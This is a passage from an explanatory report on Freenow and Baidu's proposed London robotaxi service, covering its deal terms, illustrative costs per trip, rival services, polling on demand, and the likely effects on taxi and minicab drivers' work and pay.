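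Freenow provides Lyft's robotaxi business with customers, experience with European regulators and human drivers for the hybrid network. Lyft needs another company's self-driving technology because it sold its own self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021. Baidu has the technology but no established taxi app in Europe. Working with Lyft saves it the expense of finding passengers one city at a time and gives it a way to grow outside China, where a licence freeze and the Wuhan suspension held Apollo Go back for much of 2026.

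Lyft has more to fall back on than Baidu if the plan fails. If ministers refused Baidu on security grounds, Freenow would still have its taxi business and could look for another developer. Baidu would lose the London market altogether, because its agreement with Uber depends on the same cars.

### The terms they have not disclosed

The most important unknown is who will own the cars. Baidu will "provide" them, which could mean selling them, leasing them or keeping ownership itself. A third company could also buy them. In the Baidu announcement, Lyft described itself as a platform and manager for "fleet owners and technology providers", and in Dallas it has planned to use self-driving cars owned by Marubeni, a Japanese trading company.

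Lyft and Baidu have not said how they will divide the fare. Lyft might keep a commission and pass the rest to Baidu, or pay Baidu a fixed amount for each car. If bookings fell by half, the companies would share the loss under a commission, but Lyft would bear most of it under a fixed payment.

It is also unclear who will buy the insurance, whether Lyft may use other developers' cars in London, how Baidu will divide its cars between Freenow and Uber, and who will pay if regulators suspend the service. If each idle car cost £62 a day in lost value, insurance and depot space, suspending a fleet of 30 for eight months, roughly the length of the disruption in Wuhan, would cost about £450,000, excluding staff pay.

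### What a ride might cost

Companies told the London Assembly that they would set fares at current levels, according to Wright. None appears to have published the cost of providing a robotaxi ride in London, so the following illustration uses assumed figures.

One car works 14 hours a day and makes 20 paid trips of 3.5 miles. It drives 100 miles in all, 30 of them empty. Passengers pay £15 a trip, of which £2.50 is VAT, leaving £12.50. The car costs £40,000 after shipping, duty and adaptation, and is worth nothing after five years. Staff cost £20 an hour, including the employer's taxes, and one remote assistant looks after ten cars. The platform takes 20% of the fare after VAT.

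| Daily cost of one car | With a safety driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | £22 | £22 |
| Insurance | £15 | £15 |
| Charging | £10 | £10 |
| Cleaning and repairs | £20 | £20 |
| Depot | £25 | £25 |
| Safety driver | £280 | none |
| Remote staff | none | £28 |
| Platform fee | £50 | £50 |
| **Total** | **£422** | **£170** |
| **Cost per paid trip** | **£21.10** | **£8.50** |

A car with a safety driver loses £8.60 on every trip, and thirty such cars would lose about £1.9m a year. More bookings could not fix this, because each car would need 39 trips a day to break even, more than it would have time to make. An early Freenow service with safety drivers would therefore be an expensive test, useful for winning approval and learning what passengers want.

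Without the safety driver, the car makes a £4 profit on each trip if it stays busy. It needs 12 trips a day to break even. At ten trips a day, the cost rises to about £14 a trip and the car loses money.

Twenty trips a day per car seems achievable for a mature service. Saha reported that Apollo Go was handling more than 250,000 trips a week in late 2025. If it had 1,500 cars then, each averaged about 24 trips a day. A new service in one London borough may take a long time to reach that rate.

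If the service had one remote worker for every three cars, the minimum in China's guidelines, remote staff would cost £93 per car instead of £28. This would raise the cost of a trip to £11.75 and eliminate almost all of the profit.

The table also leaves out Baidu's charge for its software, which is unknown, and the cost of running a London office. Suppose mapping, safety management and dealing with regulators cost £1.5m a year. With 30 cars, that would add £6.85 to the cost of each trip and turn the driverless profit into a loss, but with 300 cars it would add only about 70p. The few dozen cars that Freenow has discussed would probably lose money even when driverless, so the companies' case for investing depends on a much larger fleet later.

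### Baidu's break-even in Wuhan

Baidu said in 2024 that it expected Apollo Go to break even in Wuhan by the end of that year and make a profit in 2025. In late 2025 it reported that its cars there had broken even on "unit economics", meaning that a car's fares cover the cost of running it. That measure normally leaves out research and head-office costs, and Baidu does not appear to have published the calculation.

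Baidu argues for expanding abroad on the grounds that a service able to cover its costs at Wuhan's low fares should do well where rides cost more. In 2024, Chinese media reported Apollo Go fares of 4 to 16 yuan for trips that cost 18 to 30 yuan with a human driver. Even 30 yuan is only about £3, a fifth of the assumed London fare.

Most of the costs, including cleaning, remote assistance, insurance and rent, would be at London prices, and a small fleet would have few cars to spread them across. In Wuhan, by contrast, Baidu had hundreds of cars and an operating area of more than 3,000 square kilometres, about twice the size of Greater London.

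The RT6's low price, a little over £20,000 in China, is a limited advantage. In the illustration, the vehicle accounts for 13% of the driverless car's daily cost. A rival whose car cost £120,000 instead of £40,000 would pay £2.20 more per trip, and could make up the difference with fewer remote staff or fewer hours without passengers.

Wuhan has also become a weaker example since the March 2026 stoppage, because a break-even figure for a normal day does not account for months without fares.

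### Rival services in December 2026

Uber and Wayve are the only companies known to be carrying passengers in self-driving cars booked through ride-hailing apps in London. The Associated Press's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) described the service they launched on 3 September as the city's first with self-driving taxis. Wayve operates the cars, electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL robocab trial gains cautious backing*.

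| Service | Cars in London | Carrying the public? | Person at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Wayve | Up to 15 | Yes, since 3 September | Yes |
| Freenow and Baidu | Not disclosed | No | Yes |
| Waymo | 24 or 100 | No | Yes |
| Uber and Baidu | Not disclosed | No | Yes |
| Uber and Pony.ai | None reported | No | Tests only planned |

The London Assembly (2026) put Waymo's fleet at 100 vehicles in its call for evidence, but its page on the same investigation gives 24, possibly because the figures come from different dates. Either number is enough to gather test data quickly, and Waymo already runs driverless services in American cities. It had planned to open one in London in 2026, according to Saha, but by September Kersley was explaining why no driverless taxis would arrive that year.

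Waymo's main advantage over Baidu is its published safety record, which gives regulators more to examine. Its disadvantage is that it has no human drivers of its own to send when a trip goes beyond its service area. It could solve that by working with an existing app, as it does with Uber in Austin and Atlanta.

Uber is working with several robotaxi developers in London. Besides Wayve, it has an agreement with Baidu and hoped to start testing under it in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) linked the road tests that began in late July to both Uber and Lyft, which would put Uber about a month late. According to EconoTimes, Uber is also planning London tests with Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi developer founded by former Baidu engineers. If the government excluded Chinese systems, Uber would lose two of its three suppliers but keep its existing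 service.

Baidu is Freenow's only known robotaxi supplier, and it also works with Freenow's largest competitor. Both apps could offer the same RT6, so Freenow would have to compete on price, waiting time and the black cabs it can send when no robotaxi is available.

Launching second may not hurt Freenow much, because passengers can keep several apps on their phones and compare them in seconds. But if Mayor Sadiq Khan got the power to cap robotaxi numbers and set a low cap, the companies already operating might take most of the places before Freenow was ready. Baidu would then have to choose which app got its cars.

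### How many Londoners would use one

The companies' main evidence of demand is a survey in which 58% of Londoners said they would be likely to try an autonomous vehicle. But Freenow paid for the survey, which also implied that up to 52% might already have ridden in one. Even in cities with robotaxis, only somewhat more than a third of people questioned by the research firm Kadence had done so. This adds to the doubt about what Freenow's respondents had in mind.

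YouGov's June survey for the Greater London Authority (GLA), which includes the Assembly, is a better guide. YouGov told respondents that the vehicles were also known as driverless taxis or robotaxis, which left less room for confusion. In the GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), 29% were likely to use them (7% very likely and 22% fairly likely), while 39% were very unlikely to.

The gap of 29 percentage points between the two surveys is too large to be random error, which is about two or three points in samples of this size. Some of the gap is probably due to the difference between trying a robotaxi and using one regularly, which matters because a business needs regular customers.

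Some of the other results are discouraging for Freenow. Only 17% of respondents would trust robotaxi companies with their personal data, even without any mention of a Chinese supplier. People in inner London were more willing to ride than those in outer London, which includes Brent. Just 12% worried about cost, while 48% doubted that the cars could handle unexpected situations, so a good safety record may do more than a discount to win over doubters.

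National poll results vary with the question. The Harris Poll UK's *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* found that 40% of adults would be likely to consider a driverless taxi in a city. When Opinium asked people to choose, 71% preferred a human driver and 8% a driverless car. When YouGov asked people to choose between the two at the same price and convenience, 85% picked the human driver. Freenow's customers would face a similar choice if robotaxi fares matched current ones.

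There could be enough riders for a small fleet even if most people did not like robotaxis, though. Thirty cars making 20 trips a day would provide about 219,000 rides a year. London has roughly 7 million adults, and if the 7% who are very likely to use robotaxis each took one ride every two years, they would more than fill the cars. In Brent alone, which has about 260,000 adults, the same share is some 18,000 people, who would each have to ride about once a month. Weak demand is therefore unlikely to stop a launch, but a service confined to one borough could take longer to fill its cars.

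Attitudes may soften as people see the cars. Kadence reported that in a 2026 poll in San Francisco, where Waymo has carried passengers for years, 42% of registered voters called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% a bad thing. Uber could already provide better evidence for London than a survey by publishing how many customers accept a Wayve car when the app offers one, and how many accept again.

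## What it could mean for London's taxi and minicab drivers

London had 111,263 licensed minicab drivers in late July 2026, according to TaxiPoint's *HUGE RISE* (2026), and 15,938 black cab drivers in early May, according to TaxiPoint's *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?* (2026). That is about 127,000 people, seven in eight of whom drive minicabs. Some hold a licence without working full time.

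Long before robotaxis arrived, London's taxi drivers were falling in number and its minicab drivers were increasing. TfL's *Licensing information* (2025) lists 25,538 taxi drivers in 2013/14, and the number has since fallen by 38%. The number of minicab drivers has nearly doubled from 59,191 in 2009/10. TaxiPoint's *TfL licensed London private hire driver numbers surge past 110,000* (2026) reported that their number grew by more than 5,600 in the spring and early summer of 2026 alone, and that many complain of longer waits between bookings.

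### The Knowledge

Most black cab drivers have an All London licence, which lets them pick up passengers anywhere in the capital. To get one, they must pass the Knowledge, an examination on the streets within six miles of Charing Cross. Candidates learn 320 standard routes, about 25,000 streets and thousands of landmarks. After a written test, they take a series of oral examinations called appearances. The examiner names two places, and the candidate recites the most direct route between them, turn by turn. Most people take three or four years to pass.

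About a tenth of taxi drivers have a suburban licence instead, which takes less study but limits where they can look for passengers. One suburban area covers Barnet, Brent and Harrow.

Instead of the Knowledge, minicab drivers take shorter tests in route planning, English, and safety and equality rules. Taxi and minicab drivers both need a medical and a criminal record check. A new taxi driver who passes everything first time pays TfL £1,033, and a new minicab driver £463, based on the prices in TfL's *Taxi and private hire licence fees* (2026). The years of study and the vehicle are bigger burdens than the fees. A new electric taxi can cost more than £70,000, according to DM News' *The Knowledge vs. The Economy*, while a minicab driver can use an ordinary car.

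Robotaxis could harm the black cab trade before they take any of its passengers, by discouraging new drivers from training. Someone who starts the Knowledge in 2027 may not qualify until 2030 or 2031, and has to guess how much work will be left by then. Recruitment is already very weak. TfL issued eight new taxi driver licences in the week of the May count, compared with 701 new minicab driver licences in one week of July.

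### What drivers earn

TfL sets the metered fares for black cabs, while minicab companies set their own prices. The best recent evidence on minicab pay is *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), which analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the UK. After Uber began to vary prices and pay by algorithm in 2023, the drivers' average hourly income before costs, adjusted for inflation, fell from about £22 to about £19, and they waited longer for jobs. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. No similar study of black cab drivers appears to exist.

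At £19 an hour, a 40-hour week brings in £760. If the car, insurance and charging cost £250 a week, the driver keeps £510, or £12.75 an hour, almost exactly the adult minimum wage. The IWGB, a union that represents minicab drivers, argues in *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026) that its members often earn less than the minimum wage after costs. The calculation makes that plausible, and it means many drivers could not afford to lose much income.

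### How many drivers' work a fleet could do

If a robotaxi makes 20 paid trips a day, seven days a week, as in the earlier cost illustration, it completes 140 trips a week. A full-time driver who makes 12 trips a day, five days a week, completes 60. Each robotaxi would then do the work of about 2.33 drivers.

| Robotaxis | Trips a day | Drivers' work, if every ride replaces an existing one | Drivers' work, if half the rides are new |
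|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 117 | 58 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 1,167 | 583 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 11,667 | 5,833 |

In the first case, 50 cars would match the work of about 0.1% of London's licensed drivers, 500 cars 0.9% and 5,000 cars 9%. The cars' share of the work would be somewhat higher, because many drivers work part-time.

The fleet that Freenow has discussed is at the top of this table. Uber's is even smaller. Kersley reported that Uber launched its London service with 12 Wayve cars on an app with 45,000 licensed drivers. In one week in July, the number of minicab drivers rose by 595. Two weeks of growth at that rate would add at least as much competition as 500 robotaxis.

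A fleet of 5,000 is a long way off but plausible. Waymo told reporters it had operated 1,000 cars in San Francisco, according to Chan. London would have about 11,000 robotaxis if it had as many per resident as San Francisco.

Most drivers are self-employed, so they would probably each get slightly fewer bookings and some would eventually give up, rather than 1,167 people losing their jobs on one day. The effect would also vary by area. If 50 robotaxis all worked in Brent, the minicab drivers who wait for jobs around Wembley would notice them much sooner than drivers in Croydon.

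### Evidence from Wuhan

The most relevant measurement comes from Wuhan, where Yu and colleagues estimated that Baidu's Apollo Go reduced taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9% in the short run. They used more than 200,000 daily income records and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in income among drivers exposed to a new competitor with the change among other drivers over the same period. This removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a holiday or a weak economy.

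In a separate survey, the drivers linked robotaxis to longer hours, more stress and a greater wish to find other work. Those answers are weaker evidence than the income records, because drivers who resent robotaxis may blame them for other problems.

A fall of 10.9% is large for a fleet of hundreds of cars in a city of more than 13 million people. One explanation is that Baidu's heavy discounts, reported in press extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, forced down what others charged. The companies plan to match current fares in London, so a fleet of the same size should hurt drivers less at first. The method also may not have fully separated Apollo Go's effect from that of other pressures on taxi drivers, such as competition from ordinary ride-hailing.

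If it did happen in London, take-home pay would fall by more than 10.9%, because a driver's costs would not fall with the bookings. The driver in the earlier example would take in £677 a week instead of £760 and keep £427 instead of £510, a cut of 16%. Hourly pay would fall to £10.68.

In June 2024, a Wuhan taxi company asked for limits on Apollo Go and said it had taken four of its 159 cars off the road since April because of falling income. CNBC reported on the appeal but could not verify the document. Apollo Go declined to comment on the effect on jobs.

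### Evidence from American cities

San Francisco has had more robotaxis than almost any other city, and it still has human drivers. Employment in taxi and limousine firms there grew by 7% in 2024 and total pay by 14%, according to official data. But those figures leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who are self-employed, and Waymo opened to the general public only in the middle of that year.

Gridwise, a company whose app tracks drivers' earnings, has better data on these drivers. Between July 2024 and July 2025, hourly pay fell in all four robotaxi cities it covered, with drops ranging from 3.8% in Phoenix to 6.9% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and Austin in between. Nationally, hourly pay rose by 1.0%, as The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* reported. In January 2026, Gridwise Analytics (2026) added Atlanta and found hourly pay falling in only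 three of the five cities. Across the five cities combined, drivers were also completing fewer trips per hour.

The newest figures look better for drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. In San Francisco, the median price of a ride stayed at $16.95, but the platform's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Drivers may have worked longer hours, so their hourly pay may not have risen by 16%.

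Uber and Lyft may have accepted smaller fees to keep drivers and hold down prices against Waymo. Freenow might have less reason to do so in London because it would control both the robotaxis and the human drivers' bookings, although platform fees also fell in Atlanta, where passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber.

All the Gridwise reports compare whole markets, and Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes, such as a local law or a jump in the number of drivers. The reports are therefore weaker evidence of cause than the Wuhan study, although they cover more cities and a longer period.

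Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says human drivers' earnings grew faster in its robotaxi markets than in the rest of the United States, according to Sherwood News. This conflicts with the 2025 figures for Austin and Phoenix, and Uber does not appear to have published the data behind the claim. PYMNTS's *With 200 Million Monthly Users, Uber Readies for Autonomous Rides* reported that Uber also says robotaxis increased total demand in Austin and Atlanta, but warns against generalising from San Francisco.

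Robotaxis are not always cheaper than cars with human drivers. A price comparison by the fare-tracking company Obi found that Waymo cost about 12.7% more than Uber in San Francisco, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*. Some passengers evidently prefer a driverless car despite the higher price, so human drivers can lose customers even when they charge less.

### Do robotaxis create work for human drivers?

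New robotaxi rides don't by themselves benefit drivers. In the table, a fleet whose rides are half new still harms drivers, but half as much as a fleet with no new rides. Drivers gain only if robotaxis also lead people to book more human-driven rides.

Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, found some evidence that this can happen. They studied customers of a large Asian ride-hailing platform who had requested both robotaxis and ordinary cars. Which kind a customer got depended on what was available at the time, so it was close to random. Customers who got a robotaxi then took 23.2% more rides a week on the platform than they otherwise would have. They also booked 10.2% more ordinary rides through requests that did not include a robotaxi.

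Part of that increase came from other platforms. Customers who used several apps moved towards the one with robotaxis, so its drivers gained work that other drivers probably lost. Customers who used only one app also took more ordinary rides, which Shen and colleagues call suggestive evidence that the market grew. They measured customers' trips, not drivers' pay.

The gains were also limited to areas with robotaxis. Elsewhere, customers who used several apps booked less on the platform than before. A launch in Brent could therefore benefit Freenow's drivers there while its drivers in other boroughs lose bookings to Uber.

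Uber's arrival is another precedent. *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) used American tax records to follow taxi drivers before and after ride-hailing reached their city. Low-earning drivers became more likely to leave the trade, while high earners mostly stayed. Both groups earned less in cities that did not limit the number of taxis, but the losses were smaller or absent in more heavily regulated cities. London does not cap its taxis or minicabs, so it resembles the cities where drivers earned less. However, some taxi drivers could switch to driving for the ride-hailing apps, which they cannot do when the competitor is a driverless car.

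Longer-term forecasts have much less evidence behind them. Khosrowshahi said on a podcast that robots could handle most of Uber's trips in 15 to 20 years, but probably not in 10 (Fortune (2026)). A theoretical working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review suggests that a badly managed mix of robotaxis and human drivers could lower drivers' income and worsen the service.

### What Freenow and the unions argue

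Danny O'Gorman, Freenow's UK manager, argues that robotaxis will "grow the pie" by making cars easier to get and persuading people to leave their own at home. In TaxiPoint's *‘NOT COMPARABLE’*, he said black cabs would remain faster because they can use bus lanes and stop on double yellow lines. He also expected human drivers to keep working in extreme weather and on trips where passengers need physical help.

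Frank O'Beirne, a black cab driver, gave Chan an example of such help. He had driven two blind passengers to Leicester Square, parked, and walked them across the road to a restaurant in the basement of a casino, which he said they "would never have found" themselves.

Most of these advantages belong to black cabs. Minicabs generally cannot use bus lanes, and their drivers have not taken the Knowledge. Robotaxis could most easily take over ordinary booked trips across Brent, and minicab drivers do most of those. O'Gorman's reassurance is therefore least convincing for minicab drivers, who make up seven-eighths of London's taxi and minicab drivers.

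The unions' figures have the opposite weakness. In June, delegates at the GMB union's congress warned that robotaxis could destroy up to 300,000 livelihoods, according to PHTM's *UBER AND WAYVE TO LAUNCH DRIVERLESS CABS IN LONDON THIS SUMMER* (2026). The IWGB says the country has 300,000 drivers, including 100,000 in London. GMB's figure would therefore mean that every driver loses their job, and it does not specify by when. At the rate in the table, it would take about 43,000 robotaxis to match the work of 100,000 full-time drivers in London.

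The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) has warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs. In July it asked the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, to pause the London deployment, according to Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*. The companies reply that robotaxis and human drivers can coexist. Waymo's Ethan Teicher told Chan, "We're not here to replace anyone," and Uber's Annie Duvnjak expects both to grow. But Khosrowshahi's own forecast is hard to reconcile with permanent work for most drivers.

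### The ADCU's questions about safety drivers

When Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in September, the ADCU asked how they had recruited the safety drivers, what qualifications the drivers had and whether they had private hire licences. It also asked who would be liable if there was a collision or a passenger fell ill. TaxiPoint's *ADCU demands clarity from DfT and TfL over ‘human safety drivers’* reported that the union's general secretary, Cristina-Georgiana Ioanitescu, advised Londoners not to use the cars until the companies, TfL and the Department for Transport had answered.

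TaxiPoint confirmed that each car has a TfL-licensed driver aboard. That driver has passed the same medical and criminal record checks as any other minicab driver. TfL said it would "closely monitor" the cars and "take immediate action if passenger safety is compromised", according to The Irish Times.

Neither reply covers recruitment or the extra training needed to supervise software for hours and take over in a second. Uber, Wayve and the regulators do not appear to have answered the union on those points. Freenow could avoid the same dispute by publishing its training and vetting standards before its cars carry passengers.

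### Where the forecast of 38,000 jobs comes from

Ministers have repeatedly promised that self-driving vehicles will create 38,000 jobs. Huseyin (2025) reported in *AV industry could add £42bn to UK economy by 2035, says Alexander* that Heidi Alexander, then transport secretary, linked the figure to bringing forward pilots of driverless services. The law firm Shoosmiths (2025) then presented the figure as a projected result of the passenger permit scheme.

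The figure of 38,000 jobs predates both policies. It comes from a forecast made in 2020, Connected Places Catapult's *Market Summary for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. In its central scenario for 2035, 23,400 people across the UK would make the technology for self-driving vehicles, about 80% of them in software, and another 14,600 would work for their suppliers. The forecast covers cars, vans, lorries and buses, including private cars that still need a driver some of the time.

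The estimate of 23,400 direct jobs depends heavily on its assumptions. It falls to 8,000 if few people buy the vehicles and rises to 53,800 if many do. If North America adopts them faster than Europe, the estimate is 11,400.

The forecast does not subtract jobs that drivers might lose. Connected Places Catapult calls the direct technology jobs "net additional" because they would not replace existing manufacturing jobs, but it explicitly leaves out any fall in demand for conventional taxi services. The 38,000 figure therefore cannot be used to judge whether self-driving vehicles would increase or reduce total employment.

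The £42bn that ministers quote with it is also misleading. It is the forecast value of UK sales in 2035, and most of it is the price of the vehicles, many of which would be imported. In the same forecast, the direct contribution to the economy is about £9bn.

Freenow's service would contribute few of the 38,000 forecast jobs, because Baidu develops the driving software mainly in China. Wayve would contribute more, because it employs software engineers in Britain.

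### New jobs and help for drivers

A London service would need people to clean, charge and repair cars, answer passengers, provide remote guidance to the software and recover stranded vehicles. Suppose 500 cars run for 14 hours a day, each needs an hour of depot work a day, and one remote assistant looks after ten cars. With 40-hour weeks, that would employ about 88 people in depots and 123 in remote assistance, a total of 211 jobs compared with 1,167 drivers' worth of work. With one assistant for every three cars, the total would be about 500 jobs. Some of the remote jobs might not be in London.

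Testing creates more work for drivers, but only temporarily, because the cars will no longer need safety drivers if the tests succeed. Fifty cars running 14 hours a day with a safety driver would need about 123 full-time drivers, slightly more than the 117 whose work the cars would match. Minicab drivers already hold the licence this job requires once the cars carry passengers.

GMB wants retraining, help moving to other jobs and a transition plan before driverless services start. Its regional organiser, Matthew Wright, also asked how society would cope with lost tax revenue and higher unemployment (Parker-Dean, 2026, in *Self-driving 'robotaxis' in London 'worrying development'*). The London Assembly's transport committee backed a transition plan in October. Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly, told GMB London that politicians "must not be afraid to say no to robocabs".

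O'Gorman has asked for financial support for taxi drivers. In GB News' *London's iconic black cab industry could be 'on brink of collapse'*, he complained that such support from TfL and the government had become "almost non-existent" while the costs of the Knowledge and licensing rose. It would help people enter the black cab trade, but not minicab drivers who lose bookings to robotaxis.

No one appears to have announced a funded scheme for those drivers, and Freenow does not appear to have promised them retraining or priority for the new jobs. Opposition from drivers can delay a launch. In February, New York Governor Kathy Hochul scaled back plans for robotaxis outside New York City after taxi drivers objected, according to The Irish Times. TfL could press for a commitment to drivers in its talks with Freenow before the formal request for consent.
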